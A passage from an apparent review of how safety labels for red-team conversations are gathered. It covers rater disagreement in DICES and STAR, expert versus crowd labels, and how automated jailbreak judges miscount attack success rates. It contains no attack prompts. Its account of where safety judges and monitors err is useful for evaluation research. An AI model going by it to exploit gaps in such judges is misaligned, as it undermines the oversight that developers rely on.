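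The comparison can also identify outvoted groups only when they find the majority too lenient. Groups that find the majority too strict are outvoted too, but a policy model has no rules for "safe" that could reveal this. The researchers suggest adding the rules of under-represented groups to the majority's model, which would allow any group to make the policy stricter but none to make it more lenient.

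### The nineteen raters with poor-quality work

This analysis covered all 123 raters, including the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues had removed for rushing, giving every conversation the same label or otherwise doing poor work. Wang and colleagues excluded them from their analysis of the same conversations. These 19 make up 15% of the pool, and their labels could easily look like misreadings of the task.

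A rater who calls every conversation unsafe will do so even when the user was offensive and the chatbot behaved well. The policy model may then contain a rule about the user's behaviour that the experts' model lacks, even though the rater misunderstood nothing. A rater who skims a red-team conversation probably notices the most offensive words, which are often the attacker's.

The published results do not show how much of the "misreading" came from these 19 people, but the wording of the questions makes it unlikely that all of it did. Repeating the analysis with only the other 104 raters would show how much did. If the pattern disappeared, the laboratory should screen its raters better; otherwise, it should rewrite the questions.

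The 19 raters could also have affected the comparisons between groups. Eight of them were Millennials, or 22% of that age group, compared with about 13% of the other two. If 12 of the 28 remaining Millennials called a reply unsafe, their majority verdict would be "safe". Adding eight "unsafe" votes would bring the count to 20 out of 36 and change the verdict. Raters who weren't paying attention might therefore partly explain the Millennials' rule about the flat Earth.

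Even after the screening, Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge, more work is needed to separate sincere differences from rater error and poor task design.

### Does a rule that predicts a rater show the rater's reason?

A policy model can predict a rater's labels and still give the wrong explanation for them. The Millennials' rule could reflect a difference in values, if the raters believe that a chatbot should always correct a falsehood. It could equally reflect a different reading of the conversation, if they took the chatbot's warmth for agreement, or a misunderstanding of the task, if they judged the user's claim instead of the reply. All three would produce the same label. The researchers accept that their method shows what raters disagree on but not why.

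The rule for the tea conversation is even harder to accept as a reason. It required false claims, "manipulative or coordinated misinformation", a user discussing a possible action and a chatbot that refuses to answer or comply. Few people would object to tea for a cough for those reasons, so this combination of concepts probably just happened to single out the right conversation.

Such coincidences arise easily because 54 concepts allow 24,804 combinations of three and 316,251 of four, while DICES-350 has only 350 conversations. To check the groups' rules, the researchers took the conversations that one group called unsafe and another called safe, and calculated how many of them only the stricter group's unique rules could identify. These rules generally did identify such conversations, but the researchers appear to have used the same conversations to derive the rules, so some success was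 guaranteed.

The concepts are also less neutral than the method requires. They are supposed to record only what is in a text, so that any difference between policy models comes from the raters. "Weaponry" meets that standard fairly well, but the DICES list also includes "harassment or insults" and "non-violent unethical behavior". Raters often disagree about whether a remark is an insult, but here a language model labels it in advance, and the same label is used for every rater.

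A more direct test would change the instructions. If the laboratory told raters to ignore the user's words and a disagreement disappeared, the cause would probably be a misunderstanding. If it said that deflection counts as safe, some raters would change their labels without complaint, which would suggest they had only been unsure of the rule. Others might follow the new rule but say it was wrong, and their objection would be about values. The researchers leave such studies to future work.

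### When raters lack the knowledge to judge

The three causes don't cover a rater who understands the instructions and shares the laboratory's values but still can't tell whether a response is dangerous. Wan and colleagues had this problem when they labelled responses to attacks. An annotator who can program can judge whether code would work, but may be unable to check a claim about the history of an unfamiliar country and may accept an invented one as plausible.

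Two raters who differ in this way disagree about a fact. To settle it, the laboratory needs someone who knows the subject, or a way for raters to look up the answer. More task training, clearer rules or a debate about values won't settle it. The disagreement over tea may also be factual, if the college-educated raters knew of a medical reason for caution that the others didn't.

A rule can reduce how much raters need to know. Wan and colleagues' rule for weapons and hacking ignores whether the steps would work, so a rater can apply it without knowing any chemistry. But raters then give useless instructions the same label as instructions that could kill someone. For fake news, raters must still judge whether the text could plausibly cause harm, so their own knowledge still matters.

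Raters may also not know the company's policies. Wang and colleagues describe a friendly exchange about fireworks on the Fourth of July that experts marked as unsafe because it discussed regulated goods. Fireworks laws vary between American states, so a rater might see nothing wrong with the exchange. Ordinary raters and experts reported policy breaches at similar rates, but often in different conversations. Their judgments of policy breaches had a correlation of 0.39, compared with 0.70 for their judgments of political affiliation. Wang and colleagues note that some policies depend on sensitive or internal information, which a company may be unable to share with outside raters.

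The first question in DICES asked raters whether the conversation was comprehensible and on a familiar topic, so an analyst could use the answers to check whether people disagree more about subjects they don't know. But the quality checks penalized raters who often reported that a conversation made no sense, so a rater who admitted to being confused was more likely to be removed than one who guessed.

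## When experts and ordinary raters differ, whose label should count?

Besides the crowd's ratings, every conversation in DICES-350 has a gold label from in-house safety experts. The gold label differed from the crowd's majority vote in 34% of conversations. In 30% of all conversations the experts said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe", and in 4% the reverse. A laboratory that used the dataset to train or test a model would have to pick one set of labels, and its choice would change the verdict on about 119 of the 350 conversations.

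### Where the 34% comes from

The experts were staff who write rater guidelines and oversee safety evaluations. Aroyo and colleagues report that one expert labelled each conversation and gave a reason, and that a pool of five then verified the label. This should catch mistakes, but an expert checking a colleague's label may accept one they wouldn't have chosen alone. The process also produces a single label, which can't show how often the experts would have disagreed working separately.

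Aroyo and colleagues drew the sample so that about half the conversations had an "unsafe" label. If that holds for the gold labels, the comparison looks roughly like this:

| | Crowd majority: unsafe | Crowd majority: safe |
|---|---|---|
| Experts: unsafe | 20% | 30% |
| Experts: safe | 4% | 46% |

Experts and the crowd agree on 66% of the conversations, but chance would give 50%, so kappa is only 0.32. The crowd's majority labels only two in five of the experts' "unsafe" conversations "unsafe" too, while the experts agree with about five in six of the crowd's "unsafe" labels.

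Majority voting makes the crowd look more lenient than its members are. If 45 of 104 raters call a reply unsafe, the crowd's label is still "safe", and an expert who calls it unsafe is counted as disagreeing with the crowd, just as if no rater had objected. Individual raters said "unsafe" 33% of the time, but their majority did so for only about 24% of conversations. The experts said "unsafe" for 50%, which is 26 points above the majority's figure and 17 points above the average rater's, so the majority rule accounts for roughly a third of the gap. Lowering the threshold to 40% of raters would produce agreement on some of the 30% of conversations that only the experts called unsafe. It would probably also add to the 4% that only the crowd called unsafe.

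The order in which researchers combine the answers can also change a reply's label. The DICES conversations come from a corpus that Google collected for LaMDA, an earlier chatbot model. In *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022), three crowdworkers checked each reply against a list of safety objectives, and a reply passed if at least two of them cleared it on each objective. Suppose one rater thinks a reply gives financial advice, another finds it gory and a third sees a stereotype. The reply passes, because each objection has only one vote. Under the DICES rule, where a single "yes" from a rater makes that rater's overall rating "unsafe", all three raters call it unsafe.

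The LaMDA team had four specialists in fairness, user experience and machine learning judge 100 conversations and name the objective behind each verdict. The specialists' answers became a reference set for checking the quality of the crowdworkers' labels. Such a check can catch careless raters, but it also penalizes raters who sincerely disagree with the experts. If a laboratory used the DICES gold labels this way, a rater who always agreed with the crowd's majority would fail 34% of the checks.

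### Applying a rule or giving an opinion

Some of the disagreement in DICES may arise because the experts and the crowd had different tasks. The experts knew the guidelines well, whereas Aroyo and colleagues wanted to capture the range of views in the crowd. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call these approaches prescriptive and descriptive, respectively.

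In prescriptive annotation, a laboratory writes down one standard and raters apply it whether or not they agree with it. Disagreement means that someone misapplied the standard or that the standard is unclear, so the laboratory has something to fix. In descriptive annotation, raters report what they think. Disagreement may then be what the laboratory wanted to learn about, and a low kappa doesn't show that anyone worked badly. Röttger and colleagues don't think either approach is better in general. They object to datasets whose makers never chose between them, because those datasets record neither a clear range of opinion nor a consistent standard.

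They tested the difference on 200 Twitter posts, with three groups of 20 annotators:

| What annotators received | Average agreement | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A question about whether they personally felt the post was hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A question about whether the post met the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same question about criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

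Chance agreement is 67% to 71% in all three groups, so lopsided labels don't explain the jump. The short definition looks like a rule, but it produced no more agreement than asking for opinions, which should worry people who run red-teaming projects. A project that gives its reviewers a one-line definition of harm is probably collecting their opinions too.

Even a stated rule leaves plenty of disagreement near the boundary. For *BabelSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark in many languages, ten annotators per item read the relevant rule and decided whether the text broke it. Their individual answers matched the benchmark's labels only 72.6% of the time for model responses, which the benchmark's makers had deliberately placed close to the line. (A language model had generated the labels, so some of the mismatches may be its mistakes.)

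The best approach to labeling red-team conversations depends on how the laboratory will use the labels. Prescriptive labels suit bounty payments, comparisons of attack success rates between versions of a model, and filters that enforce a company's policy, because in these cases the same response should get the same verdict whoever reads it. Descriptive labels are better for finding harms that the policy doesn't mention and for estimating how many users would object to a response.

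Ordinary raters can also help a laboratory decide what the rule should be. For the badger letter, the laboratory could ask a varied group of people whether a villain's letter in a comedy troubles them, use their answers to write a rule about fiction, and then have trained raters apply that rule.

Anthropic's 2022 study mixed the two approaches. Attackers used their own ideas of harm, which is the descriptive approach, but the researchers then trained a single preference model on their choices, as if all the attackers had applied the same standard.

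### Matching raters to the harm

Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, tried to combine a fixed set of rules with several kinds of expertise. In January 2024, 225 people attacked a proprietary model in 8,360 dialogues, each aimed at one rule in a safety policy. Medical professionals judged the attacks on medical rules, and fact-checkers judged those on public debate. For hate speech and stereotypes, the researchers chose raters from the group the attacker had targeted, a method they call demographic matching. For example, a dialogue that targeted Black women would normally go to Black women.

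Two raters judged each dialogue on a four-point scale, from "definitely broke the rule" to "definitely didn't break the rule", and explained their ratings. If their ratings differed by two or more points, a third person, who had to share the raters' expertise or background, read the dialogue and both explanations, then added a rating and reasons. The researchers kept all three ratings.

Raters from outside the targeted group also judged some of the dialogues, to test whether demographic matching made a difference. In-group raters said the model had definitely or probably broken the hate speech rule in 50% of cases, compared with 41% for out-group raters. For stereotypes, the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that chance could easily produce.

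The result for both rules together is less clear. The in-group figure is always 45%, but the out-group figure is 30% in the text, 39% in one table and 38% in another. The out-group rates for the two rules separately are both about 41%, and a combined rate can't be lower than both of them. None of the three figures fits, so the separate figure for hate speech is safer to rely on.

Even that nine-point gap calls for some caution. Only 17% of the dialogues had raters from both inside and outside the group, so much of the comparison is between people who read different dialogues. Matched raters also read in their instructions that members of a group are the best judges of harm to it, which may have encouraged them to look harder for harm.

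In their written explanations, in-group raters more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes. Out-group raters seemed more likely to object when the model did not challenge a user's offensive remark, and to cite a disclaimer as a reason for judging that the model had not broken the rule. Belonging to the targeted group gave attackers no clear advantage. In-group attackers got the model to break the targeted rule in 26% of attempts, compared with 29% for out-group attackers.

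### What arbitration changed

Weidinger and colleagues describe how arbitrators reasoned but not how often they changed an outcome. Most arbitrators agreed in part with each rater. In one case, the chatbot told a user, "Remember that not all white women are racist." One rater argued that a chatbot shouldn't call anyone racist because of race or gender. The arbitrator agreed with that principle but thought the chatbot hadn't broken the rule, because it was acknowledging the user's experience and rejecting a stereotype.

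Other arbitrators had to decide whether a fictional story can "promote" hatred, or whether accepting a hateful premise counts as hate. In explaining their decisions, they identified words in the policy that needed a definition. A third vote without reasons would have broken the tie but left the wording just as unclear.

The threshold for arbitration misses some cases where raters reach opposite verdicts. If one rater chooses "probably broke the rule" and the other chooses "probably didn't", their ratings are only one point apart, so no arbitrator reads the dialogue. Hearing someone else's reasons may help most in these cases.

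The researchers also did not compare arbitrators with third raters who had not seen the explanations, so we can't tell whether the explanations improved the verdicts. Agreement among the raters was modest, with an alpha of 0.50 on the full scale and 0.47 on the distinction between broken and not broken. These values are close to the kappas for Anthropic's reviewers, who were not matched, but the tasks were too different for a direct comparison.

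### The case for experts

Experts may have technical or policy knowledge that ordinary raters lack, and they can also be more consistent. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts and a pool of lay people rated emotional-support replies on three qualities, labelled Soothe, Reframe and Endorse. The experts' agreement (weighted kappa) was 0.80, 0.69 and 0.40, while the lay raters' (intraclass correlation) was 0.27, 0.26 and 0.08. The exact gaps mean little because the measures differ, but the experts' figures are much higher for all three qualities.

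In Jafari and colleagues' study, the three psychiatrists disagreed most about responses that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, and least about responses concerning ADHD. Their labels were therefore least dependable for some of the responses that could do the most harm.

In interviews, the psychiatrists described different priorities. Expert A first asked whether a response could hurt someone. Expert B cared most about whether it would lead the person to seek help, and Expert C about whether it suited the user's culture and circumstances. They disagreed most about how clearly the model stated its own limits. Expert A gave 170 responses a 4 out of 5 on this item, and Expert C gave 163 of those a 2. Averaging the two scores gives a 3, which reflects neither psychiatrist's opinion.

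Jafari and colleagues conclude that such conflicts are about values and that better measurement can't resolve them. That seems too strong for this item. Expert C gave high marks only if the model reminded users that it was an AI and not a professional. Expert A was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. A rubric could state which of these it requires, and both psychiatrists could then apply it. They would still disagree about what the rubric should require, but they could have that argument once before labelling starts, instead of repeating it in 360 separate judgements.

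The evidence that each psychiatrist had a coherent philosophy is also ambiguous. Jafari and colleagues write that 5 was the best score on every item, but later that higher harm scores meant more harm. Expert C gave the highest harm scores. If those scores meant more harm, Expert C was the strictest of the three throughout, but if they meant less, Expert C was the strictest about quality and the most lenient about harm.

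"Expert" can mean several things. The DICES experts were specialists in a company's safety guidelines, which gives them authority over whether a reply breaches those guidelines. It's less obvious what their expertise adds when the question is whether a joke about lynching is harmful.

### The case for affected groups

Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, argue that majority voting can discard the judgments of the people best placed to recognise a harm. They draw on standpoint theory, a school of feminist philosophy. It holds that what people can know depends partly on their social position, and that people who have lived with a form of oppression and thought critically about it often understand it better than others. If two such people on a panel of seven recognise a coded insult and the other five miss it, the majority label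 is "safe".

*Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024) found that a diverse pool of raters flagged socially biased AI-generated images that experts had rated safe, while the experts flagged some violent images that the diverse raters accepted. In DICES, the experts were much stricter than the other raters, so neither group is more cautious in general.

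*Whose View of Safety?* also reports that raters trained in a safety policy tend to miss bias, based on 1,000 images and their prompts. But the researchers favoured images that split the policy raters and, among those, images that the submitter called unsafe and most policy raters called safe. That selection would make policy raters look lenient even if they rarely missed anything in the wider collection. The contrast between bias and other harms is more informative, because the researchers used the same procedure for each. However, they didn't record the policy raters' demographics, so they can't separate the effect of policy training from that of personal background.

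Choosing raters by demographic group is a crude way to find the knowledge that standpoint theory describes. People in the same group often disagree with one another, as the DICES ratings showed. Fazelpour and Fleisher accept this and think standpoint theory requires it. On their account, people achieve a standpoint by working through their experience with others, so belonging to a group isn't enough, and outsiders can acquire one too. Adding more raters from the right demographic may therefore miss the relevant insight while making a laboratory falsely confident that it has included it. They recommend working with community leaders and advocacy organisations instead, but someone at the laboratory still has to decide which organisations speak for a community.

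It's also hard to show that affected groups judge more accurately. In the STAR comparison, in-group raters reported more hate speech, but that doesn't necessarily mean their labels were more accurate. Weidinger and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that affected communities have a more legitimate claim to judge offence against themselves. Group members' reactions are part of the evidence for whether a remark demeans the group, but not for whether a medical claim about the group is true.

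### The case for a written rule

A written rule lets a laboratory compare this month's model with last month's. It also lets critics read the guidelines and challenge the belief behind them, an advantage that Röttger and colleagues stress. Critics can't do this when 20 raters each apply a private standard.

This works only if outsiders can see the rule. Thoppilan and colleagues printed the LaMDA objectives in full, so a reader can dispute, for instance, their listing fireworks alongside gambling and weapons. Weidinger and colleagues published their policy's broad headings and a few examples, but not all of its specific rules. Their raters' verdicts may be just as consistent, but outsiders can't contest them in the same way.

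But raters can also apply a bad rule consistently. Thoppilan and colleagues admit that no single set of objectives can suit groups whose norms conflict. Röttger and colleagues accept that writing a rule means choosing whose belief to encode, and that this can leave out minorities who have no part in the choice. They propose involving marginalised people in writing the rules and keeping the pool of raters diverse, because rules always have gaps that raters fill with their own judgment.

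Experts and affected groups may therefore be more useful for helping to write the rules than for labelling individual conversations. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), clinicians helped write criteria for replies to users with symptoms of psychosis, and other people then applied the criteria with substantial agreement. The same approach could work for hate speech, with people who know the insults helping to write the guidance. It would work less well for rules that take technical knowledge to apply.

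No rule will anticipate every risk, however. Fazelpour and Fleisher describe an evaluator who notices a privacy risk because she knows someone could combine a model's answer with other available data. Her colleagues don't know about the data and see nothing wrong. They may all have applied the privacy rule as they understood it, and a majority vote would record her as an outlier. If the form has a box for reasons and someone reads hers, her label could lead the laboratory to change the other raters' verdicts and rewrite the rule.

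## Do automated judges remove the disagreement?

An automated judge can apply one standard to thousands of responses, which removes the disagreement that arises when one reviewer is stricter or more tired than another. But someone still has to choose the judge's definition of harm, its instructions and its cutoff, and judges set up differently give different verdicts. Developers also check their judges against human labels, so unresolved disagreement among the human raters can affect the judge's verdicts too.

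### What each kind of judge tests

The simplest judges search a response for stock refusal phrases. Wan and colleagues counted an attack as successful unless the response contained one of 37 phrases, such as "I cannot" or "unethical". This tests only whether the response sounds like a refusal. The list includes "never", so the badger letter would count as a refusal if the villain warned the widow never to touch the boiler.

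*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) compares phrase matching with the majority verdict of three experts on 100 responses. Phrase matching counted 53.2% of the failed attacks as successes, while GPT-4 with a written prompt did so for 4.8%. Both missed 13.2% of the real successes.

Safety classifiers are models trained to sort text into categories, and their training determines what they test. OpenAI Moderation receives only the response and has no category for misinformation. Meta's Llama Guard 3 also receives the request, and classifies the text as safe or unsafe. The HarmBench classifier checks whether the response is an unambiguous example of what the attacker requested, which is closer to a test of compliance.

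Researchers can also prompt a general-purpose language model to act as a judge. Some prompts are one-line requests to rate harm from 1 to 5, and others set out several rules. If the prompt doesn't define harm, the definition comes from the model's training.

A staged rubric divides the judgment into steps. StrongReject, for example, first screens out refusals, then scores the remaining responses for how specific and convincing they are. It therefore tests whether an answer would help the attacker, so a vague but offensive answer may score low.

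### Eight judges, the same responses

Researchers seldom choose among these definitions openly. Of the 76 papers in Wan and colleagues' review, 23 gave no definition of harm, 23 adopted one from earlier work, and 18 left it to the judge model. Classifiers were used in 39 papers and prompted models in 35, but human annotation in only 13.

To test how much the choice of judge matters, Wan and colleagues sent 520 harmful requests from the public AdvBench dataset to two Meta models, Llama-2 and Llama-3. They ran eight judges on the 1,040 responses, and one author labelled every response by hand. In the table, a false alarm is a response that the judge counted as a success but the author did not.

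| Judge | Success rate, Llama-2 | Success rate, Llama-3 | Successes missed, of 48 | False alarms | Kappa with annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% | | | |
| Phrase matching | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 | 0.69 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 | 0.79 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 | 0.65 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 | 0.21 |
| Prompted model, 1 to 5, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 16 | 16 | 0.65 |
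| Prompted model, yes/no, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 10 | 12 | 0.76 |
| Prompted model, 0 to 10, with criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 7 | 24 | 0.71 |
| Prompted model, yes/no, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 | 0.81 |

The success rates range from 1.9% to 7.7%, and both the lowest and highest are for Llama-3. The annotator counted 48 successes across the two models, a rate of 4.6%.

All eight judges called 918 of the responses unsuccessful and 10 successful. They split on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 responses that humans labelled successful. Of the 122 responses that at least one judge called successful, all eight agreed on only 10.

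Two judges can report similar success rates while flagging different responses. OpenAI Moderation counted 58 successes (5.6%) and the annotator counted 48, but only 13 responses were on both lists. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 as highly consistent because they gave similar numbers of "safe" and "unsafe" labels to about 3,150 responses. The totals alone don't show whether the two models flagged the same responses.

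Two of the judges ranked the models in opposite order. By the HarmBench classifier's count, Llama-2 was more vulnerable, but it had missed 16 of the 26 human-labelled successes against Llama-3 and only 5 of the 22 against Llama-2. Most of the 16 were responses to requests for misinformation, such as fake reviews. By OpenAI Moderation's count, Llama-3 was more vulnerable, but 34 of its false alarms were for Llama-3 and 11 for Llama-2. Phrase matching identified 32 of the 34 as refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. The annotator found little difference between the models, as did the other six judges. (Only OpenAI Moderation's difference remained statistically significant after Wan and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons.)

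Flagging a refusal that mentions a bomb is an error under any sensible definition. Other disagreements were about the definition itself. When asked for fake news, Llama-3 wrote an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI Moderation flagged it for violence, while the HarmBench classifier and the yes/no judge with criteria treated it as parody. People could disagree about the badgers in much the same way.

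The choice of judge matters less when the true difference between two attacks is large. Wan and colleagues tested a second attack, and every judge gave it a success rate 58 to 91 percentage points higher than the first attack's. But judges can differ by much more than they did here. *MultiBreak* (2026) reports that the success rates from two recent safety judges differed by about 30% for two of the models tested.

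The annotator wrote the criterion after labelling 520 pilot responses and was the only person to label the 1,040 responses. The best judge's kappa of 0.81 therefore measures its agreement with one person. A second person might have agreed with the annotator more or less than the judge did, so Wan and colleagues call the labels a reference point rather than the truth.

### The same instructions, different models

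Different language models can give different verdicts even when they get the same instructions. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, five models labelled responses about drugs and weapons from the BeaverTails dataset. Every pair of models, including pairs from the same family, disagreed on 10% to 20% of the responses. BeaverTails comes without detailed guidelines, which probably explains some of the disagreement.

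Models' disagreement also varies by subject. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, asked six models the same yes/no questions about two sets of responses. One set came from 56 requests about violence, crime and similar harms. The other came from 300 requests for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for automated decisions such as whom to hire. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for the English responses, with raw agreement in brackets.

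| Question | Violence and crime | Regulated advice and decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model refuse? | 0.90 (95%) | 0.40 (99.8%) |
| Is the response safe? | 0.60 (92%) | −0.04 (74%) |

Like human raters, the judges agreed more about refusal than about safety. Their disagreement over advice was partly about policy. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of these responses unsafe on the ground that a language model shouldn't give such advice at all, while the other five judges were more lenient.

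A judge can also be consistent without being right. GPT-4o-mini, which had written the advice responses, gave all of them the same safety verdict in English and in five translations. Other judges changed their verdicts when only the language changed. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash called one English answer safe although it contained no warnings, but called the Hindi translation unsafe for lacking them.

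Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, found much larger differences with a more detailed rubric. Eight models labelled the same 900 responses as refusal, evasion, compliance or gibberish, and the share they labelled as compliance ran from 1.0% to 24.8%. Three small models caused much of the spread, but without them the range was still 12.2% to 24.8%. The small models labelled most of the compliant responses as evasion. The rubric defined evasion as retreating into fiction, disclaimers or general overviews without giving harmful detail, but these models seem to have applied the label to fiction even when it contained harmful detail.

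On a second set of 900 responses, one of the small models never used the "compliance" label. It still agreed with Bin Safi's reference judge 78.0% of the time, because that judge labelled 71.6% of the responses as refusals. Bin Safi recommends printing the number of times each judge used each label, because those counts make this problem obvious.

The rubric also left some cases undecided. A model asked how to steal card data might explain how to protect it, and the rubric didn't make clear whether that was refusal or evasion. Bin Safi ruled that it was evasion, which raised the share of non-refusals in Claude Opus 5's labels by 8.9 percentage points. After two more adjustments, the share had risen from 42.3% to 58.7%. The responses were the same throughout, and the share labelled as compliance hardly changed. A reader who saw only the final non-refusal rate wouldn't know that it depended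 on how Bin Safi had classified these cases.

### Do staged rubrics help?

Dividing the judgment into steps seems to make automated judges agree more with people. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on two human-labelled datasets. Five ran on the same language model, so that only their procedures differed, while the sixth, the HarmBench classifier, is itself a model. JADES breaks each harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the response on each. It matched the human labels most often, on 92.3% of one dataset and 95.2% of the other, and StrongReject came second on both.

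JailbreakBench, which produces a single overall verdict, matched the human labels on 85.5% of the second dataset. But humans labeled only 73 of the 330 responses as successes, so labeling every response a failure would have matched 78%. Humans labeled more than a third of the responses that JailbreakBench labeled successes as failures.

The first dataset came from the developers of JADES and the second from the developers of JailMeter, both among the six judges. JADES scored highest on both datasets, so being tested on its own developers' data can't fully explain its lead. The scoring on the first dataset may have hurt JailMeter, though, because JailMeter requires a fairly complete answer to count a response as a success, while Mu also counted responses that humans labeled "partially successful". JailMeter could therefore be marked wrong for applying its own definition correctly.

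Checklists go further by giving every request its own criteria. *GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists, for each harmful request, an average of 4.3 points that a useful answer would have to contain. Scores from three judge models varied at least 76% less with these checklists than with other methods. But people still had to decide what belonged on the lists. Six safety experts reviewed them and could settle disagreements by discussion, so any dispute about what made an answer harmful would have been resolved before the models scored anything.

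*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes how the benchmarking consortium MLCommons combines a staged rubric with human calibration. Its judge first checks for a refusal, then gives two scores from 0 to 2. "Legitimization" measures how far the response treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable, and "enablement" measures how far it would help someone carry it out. For most kinds of harm, a 2 on either makes the response a violation. The badger letter might get a 1 for legitimization because it is a story that doesn't endorse the swindle. The argument would then be about enablement, and whether the line about the children gives a swindler any real help.

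Nine reviewers labelled the first 40 of the 859 responses used to calibrate this judge, and a single reviewer labelled the other 819. Agreement among the nine was 0.88 for the final verdict, 0.54 for legitimization and 0.63 for enablement. (Maple and colleagues don't name the statistic.) Agreement on the verdict can be higher because the rule can give the same verdict for different scores. If one reviewer scores a response 2 for legitimization and 1 for enablement, and another does the reverse, they disagree on both scores but agree that it is a violation. MLCommons keeps the separate scores so that such disagreements remain visible.

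The judge missed 16.4% of the responses that humans had labeled as violations and flagged 37.9% of those they had labeled acceptable. MLCommons had tuned it to miss as few violations as possible, accepting more false alarms as a result. A laboratory worried about a chatbot that refuses too much might have tuned it to raise fewer false alarms instead.

### When two success rates are comparable

Some attacks with reported success rates above 90% reached only about 30% at best in GuidedBench. The two percentages measure different things, because the GuidedBench figure is the average share of checklist points that responses satisfied, and most of the requests were new or rewritten. The gap therefore doesn't show that the earlier judges overestimated success threefold.

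Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that comparisons of success rates are common and often meaningless. They say the rates must estimate the same kind of quantity, and estimate it accurately, before they can be compared.

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which researchers reported an 89% success rate for one method and 31% for another. The first method was credited with success on a request if the best of 392 responses succeeded, but the second had only one response per request. Even if each response had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 would succeed 98% of the time. They liken this to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another.

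The second condition fails if the judge makes different mistakes on different systems. On average, the reported success rate is:

reported rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Here α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge labels as successes, and FPR is the share of failures that it labels as successes. In Chouldechova and colleagues' example, two systems are equally vulnerable and the judge is equally accurate on both. The two middle rows below follow from their other figures.

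| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Real successes recognised | 76% | 90% |
| Failures counted as successes | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Reported success rate | 46% | 60% |

System B looks 14 points more vulnerable, although the only real difference is in the judge's mistakes.

There is still a good case for using one fixed judge because, like a written rule, it applies the same definition and cutoff to every system. If it also makes mistakes at the same rates on every system, it will usually rank the systems correctly even if every reported rate is wrong. MLCommons relies partly on this when it grades systems relative to a reference system.

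But error rates can be unequal, as the HarmBench classifier's many misses on Llama-3 show. Chouldechova and colleagues also cite an earlier report that two judges often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, a mistake they rarely made with other models. The researchers recommend measuring a judge's errors separately for each system and attack method, then correcting the success rates if the errors differ.

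The formula can be turned round to make the correction:

α = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For System A this gives (0.46 − 0.16) / (0.76 − 0.16) = 0.50, and System B comes out the same. The correction works only if the error rates come from responses like those in the test. The MLCommons judge flagged 18.65% of responses to attacks in the full benchmark. With the error rates from its calibration, the formula gives an impossible true rate of −42%. The judge flagged 37.9% of acceptable responses in calibration, and at that rate it would have flagged at least 37.9% of the whole benchmark. Its false-alarm rate on the benchmark is unknown, but it must have been much lower than in calibration.

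### The people behind the labels

A judge's accuracy also depends on whose labels count as correct. An automated judge that reproduced the DICES-350 experts' labels perfectly would score 100% against the experts but 66% against the crowd's majority vote. Neither score would show that the two groups disagreed.

Researchers sometimes remove disputed cases before scoring a judge. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), which tests safety judges on Chinese questions and answers, leaves out responses whose reference labels were disputed. This is reasonable if the aim is to catch clear errors, but the scores then give little information about how a judge handles responses that people disagree about.

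*Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?* (2026) argues that automated judges inherit demographic and cultural biases from the human-labelled datasets behind them. Research on related tasks provides some evidence for this. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) compared 23 language models' ratings of offensiveness, politeness and intimacy in texts with those of human annotators. Without demographic instructions, the models' ratings were closest to those of White and college-educated annotators.

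The gap in fit between White and Black annotators was modest, averaging 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1 for models trained to follow instructions. That is like moving about a fifth of the ratings by one point on a five-point scale. The tasks didn't include safety, and the earlier comparison of GPT-4 with DICES raters found no clear demographic pattern.

When Occhipinti and colleagues told models to answer as members of particular groups, the instruction-trained models moved closer to the ratings of majority groups and further from those of minority groups, most strongly for offensiveness. A laboratory that wants to know how Black raters would judge the lynching-tree conversation would do better to ask Black raters than to have a model answer as one.

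## What do noisy or divided labels do to harmlessness training?

Anthropic's harmlessness preference model was trained on the attackers' pairwise choices, not their success ratings. Ganguli and colleagues took these choices from the 17,739 attacks on their largest prompted model. The review study's kappas of 0.32 to 0.55 are for the success ratings, so they don't measure how noisy the training labels were. Raters can agree on one kind of label but not the other. For example, they would all rate two bland refusals 0 for success, but their choice of the more harmful one would be close to random.

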